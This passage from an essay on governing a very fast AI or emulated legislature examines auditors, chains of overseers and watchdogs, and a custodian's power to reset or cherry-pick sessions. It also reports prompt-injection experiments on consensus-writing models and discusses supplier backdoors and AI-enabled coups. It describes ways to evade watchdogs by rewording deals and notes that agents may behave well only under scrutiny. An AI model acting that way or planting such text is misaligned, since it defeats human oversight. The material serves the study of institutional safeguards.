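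It is also unclear what should happen to the copy afterwards. Emulations might accept ending a copy after a subjective hour of work, which is how long Hanson expects many such tasks to take. But a copy that had followed a debate for a year would lose much more. She could retire instead, but she could not talk freely about a secret debate. The safe's operator would therefore have a reason to delete or isolate her because of what she knows.

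### Sealed auditors today

Simpler versions of the safe don't need emulations. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) considers an inventor who can't show a buyer her idea without risking that he will use it and not pay. It proposes that AI agents acting for each side meet inside secure computer hardware that releases only their final output.

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built an AI auditor for private data. It is meant to run inside secure hardware, where it reads the owner's files, and it may answer an outsider's questions only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". It keeps no memory between audits. With four possible answers, each reply carries at most two bits of information, so an outsider limited to 40 questions can learn at most 80 bits.

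Rowstron tested the auditor on the software behind 21 published computer science papers. When he deliberately gave the questioner the wrong paper, the system correctly answered all 21 times that the software did not do what the paper described. It was less consistent on matters of judgment, such as whether the software was complete. On three such questions, 18 of the 63 answers changed between two runs on the same software. Questions about whether a law is fair would presumably have the same problem.

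The test used simulated secure hardware and sent data to an outside company's model, so it lacked the design's full secrecy. The owner of the files can also plant instructions in them to fool the auditor. Rowstron's system keeps a signed record of everything the auditor reads, so investigators could later prove the fraud, but a fast legislature might have done years of further lawmaking by then. The audits with the right papers took between 20 and 85 minutes. Even the shortest would feel like two weeks to members running a thousand times faster than humans.

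### A chain of overseers

Citizens could check a fast chamber through a series of overseers, with several small jumps in speed instead of one large one. They might watch overseers running at eight times human speed, who watch a second group at 64 times, who watch a third at 512 times, who watch the chamber. If emulations cluster by speed, as Hanson expects, some might already live at each of these speeds.

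A warning can get lost at any step. If each overseer correctly passes on a genuine warning 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the warning has about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting through ten steps. Larger jumps in speed between levels reduce the number of steps, but each overseer can then read less of what the faster level produces. The table assumes that every level produces as much talk per subjective day as the imaginary chamber, and that each overseer reads for eight hours of her own subjective day.

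| Each level is faster by a factor of | Steps to *s* = 1,000 | Share an overseer can read | Chance a warning gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 15 | 100% | 46% |
| 2 | 10 | 80% | 60% |
| 8 | 4 | 20% | 81% |

The last figure is too optimistic, because an overseer who reads only a fifth of the material will probably miss more than 5 percent of the problems. But the table suggests that a few overseers who search well are better than a long chain of overseers who read everything.

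*Rapid fire governance* proposes a chain of trust for AI systems, in which each generation audits the next. The chain has to begin while humans still build the AI, because otherwise nobody could vouch for the first link. Since one broken link would ruin a chain, the essay recommends running several and letting each AI system audit the others. If three independent chains each worked 60 percent of the time, a warning would get through at least one about 94 percent of the time. But if all three relied on the same AI model, they might all miss the same problem.

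A warning would also take time to reach citizens. If each group of overseers spent one subjective week checking it, that would take 20 minutes at the fastest level, under three hours at the next and 21 hours at the slowest. Citizens would hear it after about a day, and by then another 2.7 years would have passed inside the chamber. The fastest overseers would therefore need the power to pause the chamber, and slower ones could decide whether to restart it. If each false alarm stopped the chamber for a day, one a week would cut its running time by a seventh.

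### Summaries and watchdogs

Most citizens would probably rely on an AI system to read the record for them. *Rapid fire governance* describes a personal AI for each citizen that takes in speeches, rulings and orders, picks out what matters to her and looks for contradictions. The AI should run on an open-source model whose training data anyone can inspect. If citizens used many different systems, no single company could decide what everybody learned about the chamber. But perhaps few people would check what their systems told them, just as few Habermolt users corrected their proxies.

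AI watchdogs, which search for misconduct, could connect a promise with a vote two subjective years later, which random readers can't do. They would also leave humans much less to check. Suppose that one of the day's 5,000 readings shows misconduct, and that a watchdog flags 99 percent of readings that show misconduct and 1 percent of those that don't. It would flag about 51 readings a day, and humans could check all of them. With random sampling alone, humans would have to check 4,750 readings for a 95 percent chance of catching the same offence.

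A watchdog is less useful once members learn how it works. They could run their own copy of it and reword a corrupt deal until the copy raised no alarm. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends auditing groups of AI agents at random as well as when they behave suspiciously, because agents may otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

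The written record may not contain an AI member's real reasons, so an accurate summary of it could still mislead citizens about why a law passed. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Saved states would also let auditors test what influenced a vote. Hanson expects archived copies of emulations to help courts establish what someone knew and intended. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* suggests replaying events under changed conditions. Auditors could restart the chamber from a saved state, remove a lobbyist's message and see whether it still raised the pension age to 69. They would need many replays, since the vote might change by chance, and each would take as much computing as the original debate. If the members were emulations,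 each replay would also create a hundred people who had to live through the debate again.

### How much speed and control remain

| Device | Speed left | Control left |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on every law | At most a few times human pace | A veto, but little say over what the chamber proposes |
| Vote on basic laws or on petition | High, unless laws wait for petitions to close | A veto over laws that people notice |
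| One-hour daily session | About 42 times human speed on average | 23 hours to read and object before members continue |
| Expiry dates | Full at first, less as renewals build up | A veto over old laws if humans really consider them |
| Monthly cap | Full for each law, but few laws | Time to read everything that passes |
| Random readings | Full | Good detection of common misconduct, poor for rare offences |
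| Safe | Full if the chamber doesn't wait for the answer | Informed agreement or refusal, without reasons |
| Chain of overseers | Full until an alarm | A quick stop if the overseers are reliable |
| Summaries and watchdogs | Full | Wide coverage, but members can learn to evade it |

Random readings, safes, summaries and watchdogs don't slow the chamber, because they only provide information. They give citizens control only if somebody has the power to act on that information. Votes, pauses, expiry dates and caps can stop the chamber even if nobody has detected misconduct. Of these, the monthly cap slows it the least.

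A cap of ten laws a month would work well with watchdogs and random readings. Citizens could read every law, and each day about 350 of them could spend an hour checking one reading each (51 flagged by a watchdog and 299 chosen at random). The chamber would still have eight subjective years for each law and could answer an emergency within an hour. But if two members made a single corrupt deal in language that got past the watchdog, the random readers would probably miss it too.

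## Who controls a body that exists only on computers?

Watchdogs and random readers look for misconduct by members, but they may miss misconduct by the chamber's custodian, which is whoever physically or administratively controls its computers. That could be a ministry, a cloud company or one engineer with the right password. Human parliaments depend on their staff too, but their staff can't make members forget a debate, as a custodian could. Several of the checks on members would give the custodian such power, because anyone who can pause the chamber for citizens, or restart it from a saved state for auditors, can also do so for their own purposes.

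### What a custodian could do to members

| Power | Possible abuse | What the member would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stop the chamber until a deadline has passed | Nothing, unless she can see an outside clock |
| Slowing | Run the opposition at half speed during a debate | Colleagues who talk twice as fast |
| Cutting off information | Hold back constituents' letters | A silence that could have innocent causes |
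| Inventing information | Send false letters, news or expert reports | Perhaps nothing |
| Copying | Try out threats and arguments on a duplicate | Nothing |
| Resetting | Undo a change of mind | Nothing, because the memory is gone |
| Altering | Make her more trusting | Perhaps a change in herself that she can't explain |

Colleagues might notice if one member forgot yesterday's debate, but not if the custodian reset every member to a point before it. At a thousand times human speed, an hour of debate takes 3.6 seconds. The custodian could erase that hour for the whole chamber, and outsiders would see only a short delay.

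Hanson expects most emulations to fear the theft of their minds, because a thief could torture or enslave a copy or extract its secrets. He also thinks there would be many ways to prevent such theft, and that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. But low wages would do little to protect a legislator, because her vote may be worth far more than her labour. A thief could also lobby a stolen copy a thousand times to find out which argument or threat would work on the legislator herself.

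Hanson expects simulations to keep emulations loyal. These would give the custodian another way to control members, because whoever runs the simulations decides what counts as loyalty. If members learned that anyone who questioned the custodian "failed" and was returned to an earlier saved state, they might stop questioning him, even outside a simulation.

A custodian would need few helpers. Fisher points out that institutions often avoid illegal acts because their employees might refuse to take part or might tell the public, and that most soldiers would not fire on civilians. Full automation removes these restraints. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue similarly that people who seize power have usually needed many others to cooperate, and that AI systems could replace those others. They warn about AI systems loyal to an institution's leaders, systems that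 appear neutral but have secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

The custodian of a fast legislature could get it to pass the laws he wanted without overthrowing it. When the Reichstag voted in March 1933 to let Hitler's government make laws on its own, the Nazis had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the building. Everyone could see the intimidation, and 94 Social Democrats still voted against the law. A custodian could produce a larger majority after a calm debate, with no visible intimidation.

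### Choosing among honest sessions

The custodian could do this without forging a word. Suppose that an honest session would pass a certain bill one time in ten, depending on small accidents such as who speaks first. The custodian secretly runs 22 sessions from the same saved states, publishes one in which the bill passes and deletes the rest. The chance that at least one session passes the bill is about 90 percent (1 − 0.9²²), the same as in the trick of running a safe until it answers "agree". A watchdog that read the published record would find nothing wrong, because the record would show a real debate between the real members.

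If a session lasts one subjective year, 22 of them can run side by side in the 8.76 hours that one takes, using 22 times the computing. Saving the chamber's state partway through a session greatly reduces the computing needed. Suppose the bill has to get through a committee, a debate and a final vote, each taking a third of the session, with a 46 percent chance at each stage. Its overall chance is again about one in ten. If the custodian saves the chamber after each success and repeats only the stages that fail, he will need about 2.2 sessions' worth of computing on average, compared with ten if he runs complete sessions from the beginning.

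One surprising law would not expose the custodian, since honest chambers sometimes pass unlikely bills, but several in a row might. If five consecutive bills each had a one in ten chance of passing, an honest chamber would pass all five only once in 100,000 times. Using this test requires knowing the chances, and the only good way to estimate them is to run the chamber many times on machines the custodian doesn't control. If the members are emulations, these runs raise the same ethical problem as the auditors' replays, and the custodian's own 21 discarded sessions would end the lives of 2,100 people.

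### Planted text

People with no control over the machines may also be able to steer an AI chamber. Gudiño-Rosero tested this on AI systems that write consensus statements, using opinions from a British experiment in which groups of about five people discussed policy questions. In each group, he replaced one opinion with a text designed to take over the statement, then checked whether the statement's stance (for, against or ambiguous) had changed.

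With one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, planted texts changed the stance in 57.9 percent of cases. A combination of defences reduced this to 20.2 percent, but also changed the stance of about 15 percent of statements when no text had been planted. Evenly balanced groups were the most vulnerable. A text that pushed for agreement succeeded 79 percent of the time when the original statement was ambiguous, compared with 58 percent when it was against the policy. A legislature's closest votes might therefore be the easiest to manipulate. In nearly all of the seven models tested, planted texts also worked better when they favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties than those of left-wing parties that support independence.

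The planted text by itself probably had less effect than these figures suggest. When the only defence was a filter that caught more than 99 percent of the texts, the stance still changed in 47.7 percent of cases. Many of the changes may have happened because the model had difficulty working out what the majority thought. The models were also all small, and larger ones may be harder to fool.

Gudiño-Rosero thinks operators can limit more technical attacks by restricting access to the system, whereas any citizen must be able to send it text. Restricting access helps only if the people who have it are honest. A custodian could plant a text in every member's mail and then reset any member who became suspicious. Operators could plausibly be corrupt, since prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency behind Albania's AI minister of rigging tenders.

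### Suppliers and the Anthropic ruling

A custodian runs the members, but somebody else may have made them. A company that trains AI legislators could give them a hidden loyalty before the custodian receives them. According to *Rapid fire governance*, a government can't rule out such a backdoor even if it has the finished model, so it must also audit the training data and methods. The essay proposes protecting the company's trade secrets by using AI auditors that keep no memory of an audit if they find nothing wrong.

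For emulations, the supplier is whoever scans the brain and writes the software that runs it. If the scan destroys the brain, nobody can compare the emulation with the original. Voters would have to ask people who knew the politician well whether she still seemed like herself, and those people might not notice a small change in how much she trusted a particular company just from talking with her.

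American judges have recently had to decide whether a supplier's influence over an AI model is a danger in itself. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the AI company Anthropic refused to authorise the use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the Department of War formally notified the company that its products were a supply-chain risk. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began to remove Claude from its systems.

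In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic had told the court that it cannot access Claude or switch it off once the department deploys it (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). If so, Anthropic could influence Claude only through how it built the model or its later versions.

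The judges disagreed about whether motive mattered. The law defines a supply-chain risk by listing acts, from sabotage to "otherwise manipulate", and Anthropic argued that all of them imply ill intent. The majority held that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had deceptive sabotage in mind. She objected that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing to enforce openly agreed limits that the department found unreasonable.

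The ruling does not show that Anthropic ever tampered with Claude, and the court gave the department extra deference because the case concerned national security. The ruling may not be final, since Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. In August, a federal court in California had already ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation.

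The majority's indifference to motive makes sense for a legislature, because a supplier who steered the chamber with good intentions would still be governing without a mandate. Henderson's distinction between open and hidden limits matters at least as much. Citizens might well want AI legislators that refuse to help cancel an election, but a government that wanted to cancel one could call that refusal manipulation. It would be better to require suppliers to publish every limit and to let a human parliament approve the list.

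Removing a supplier also moves its power to someone else. An army becomes less dependent on an outsider when it runs a model on its own machines without the maker's involvement, but a legislature that runs on the executive's machines depends on the people it is supposed to restrain.

### Who may switch it off?

Control of the machines can also be a legitimate democratic check. Parliaments won much of their power by refusing money to kings, and Fisher's plan to let Congress cut off funding for the executive's computing would be a modern version of this. On this view, a fast legislature that no human could stop would be more dangerous than one whose computers a custodian could turn off.

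Fisher keeps the members of Congress human, so they would still be there if somebody cut off their AI systems. He doesn't discuss who might switch off a Congress that existed only on computers. Giving each branch a switch for the other would be dangerous, even though it looks fair, because whichever acted first would win. Two fast bodies that distrusted each other would both have reason to strike early, and at a thousand times human speed, a one-second head start is equivalent to almost 17 minutes for a human.

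Letting the executive alone control the switch would be worse. In September 2019 the British government suspended Parliament for five weeks, and the Supreme Court ruled two weeks later that the suspension was unlawful. If a chamber running a thousand times faster than humans had been switched off for those two weeks, it would have lost 38 subjective years of work. Its members would not experience the pause, but they might wake up to find that the executive had governed without them while keeping its own fast systems running.

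Publicly pausing a whole chamber does not change its members, and everyone can see that something is wrong. But someone who can choose what members read, remember or believe is in effect the legislator. A country could therefore let human judges or a human parliament pause the chamber, but forbid anyone from resetting or altering members except on terms those members accepted before taking office.

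A custodian who could pause members individually might also steer the chamber by stopping the opposition just before a vote, so a pause should apply to everyone. It should also stop the executive's fast systems, so that the executive has less to gain from a pause. It should end automatically after, say, a day unless a human parliament votes to extend it. The American constitution forbids Congress to cut a federal judge's pay while the judge is in office. A similar rule could protect the chamber's electricity and computing budget, so that nobody could shut the chamber down by not paying the bill.

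### Dividing the keys

Rules like these do little if one person can secretly ignore them. The obvious remedy is to divide control. Cryptographers can split the key to an encrypted mind into five pieces so that any three, but no fewer, unlock it. A country could give the pieces to holders such as the government, the opposition, a court, a university and a foreign ally. The results below assume that each holder has an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt.

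| Pieces needed out of five | Chance that corrupt holders can unlock the mind | Chance that they can block everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three pieces protects equally against misuse and obstruction. A country could also set different thresholds for different powers. It might let any two holders pause the chamber, since a mistaken pause only causes delay, but require four to restore members from a saved state.

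The protection depends on the holders being independent. If all five use equipment from one supplier, and that supplier has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the risk that someone can misuse a three-piece key rises from 0.9 percent to nearly 11 percent. The same problem arises if one government appoints all five, or if one cloud company stores all the pieces.

Keys also protect a mind only while it is stored. To run, the mind has to be unlocked in a machine's memory, where the operator might read or change it. Makers of secure processors try to prevent this by having the chip encrypt its memory and sign a statement identifying the program it is running. Outsiders can check the signature, a process called attestation, to confirm that the machine has loaded the approved chamber software.

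Attestation has known weaknesses. In 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server, which a custodian has, could extract secret keys from recent secure processors, including attestation keys, using equipment costing less than $1,000. The chip's manufacturer also becomes a sort of custodian, since everyone relies on its keys. And attestation alone would not stop a custodian from running 22 sessions and publishing only one, because each would be a genuine run of the approved program.

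### Running the session somewhere else

To prevent that, he must not be able to choose which session counts. Before each session, he could publish digital fingerprints of the members' saved states and of everything they will read. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters the file. Officials would draw the session's random numbers only after that, perhaps by rolling dice in public as election auditors do. These numbers would settle matters of chance, such as who speaks first. If the same states, reading matter and random numbers always give the same debate, running it 22 times produces 22 identical records.

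The custodian has to publish the fingerprint of the members' post before the random numbers are known. If he knew the numbers first, he could try adding one harmless letter after another until he found one that led to the result he wanted. A long session would therefore need fresh random numbers as new letters came in. Public "randomness beacons" already issue a number every minute or so, and a minute is about 17 hours to a member running at a thousand times human speed. The custodian could close the post once per subjective day, publish its fingerprint and then wait for the next number.

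Rival custodians could run the same session themselves to check that he had followed the procedure. If three custodians are honest, their records will match word for word. If one record differs, comparing it with the other two shows which custodian is at fault, which would be impossible with only two records. Computers that split a calculation among many chips can round numbers slightly differently each time, and a small difference could grow into a different vote. To prevent this, the custodians would have to fix the order of every calculation, which would slow the session somewhat. Running the session three times would also triple the cost and the number of emulated members.

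Matching records prove only that the custodians used the same inputs, which could include the same false news. Citizens could help check the inputs without thinking as fast as the chamber does. If the custodians published a list of digital fingerprints for the letters they delivered, anyone who had written to the chamber could check that her letter was on it. It would be easy to prove that a letter was missing, but detecting forged letters from people who didn't exist would require a register of voters' digital signatures.

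Three hostile countries could each host a complete copy of the chamber and exchange only digital fingerprints with the others. They couldn't split a single session between them, because members running this fast have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to talk normally. Light takes a fiftieth of a second to cross 3,000 kilometres and return, so members would wait about 20 subjective seconds for confirmation that a vote was valid.

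More sites also make the chamber harder to destroy. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends storing an institution's values in many places so that no local accident could wipe them out. But the risk of theft is a reason to keep the number of sites small. If each site has a 1 percent chance per year of having its copies stolen, the chance of a theft from at least one of ten sites is nearly 10 percent per year, and a thief needs only one stolen chamber for rehearsals.

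### Inspectors who distrust each other

Shulman describes how hostile states could use emulations to inspect each other. Each state contributes copies of someone it trusts to a joint team of inspectors, which runs inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering. Every inspector can examine the data the team receives and has a separate way to warn the world. The inspectors' messages are short and public, so they can't contain hidden secrets. The team regularly returns to its saved state, which erases what it has learned, so a country can let it look at everything without fearing that the others will use the information in an attack.

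Shulman was thinking of treaties against dangerous technology, but such a team of inspectors could also watch a custodian. Inspectors from the government and the opposition, running as fast as the chamber, could see an unauthorised reset as it happened. But the inspectors would be reset too, and a team that forgot each week could not notice that the custodian's favourite bills had been passing suspiciously often, so someone outside would have to keep count. The inspectors would also run on computers, so a custodian who could deceive the members might deceive the inspectors as well. Shulman's safeguard is that everyone can read the program and examine its data, which again depends on trustworthy hardware.

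Humans can guard the hardware. Replacing a chip, attaching a device to a memory module or carrying a disk out of a building takes minutes, even if the minds inside the machines run a thousand times faster than people. Guards from rival parties could watch the doors, cables and power supply around the clock, and no one could authorise a change to the machines without them. A custodian who wanted to tamper with the machines would then need several people to agree, and any of them could refuse or tell a journalist. This would restore some of the protection that Fisher fears automation will remove. However, the guards would not detect changes that a custodian made to the software from his desk.
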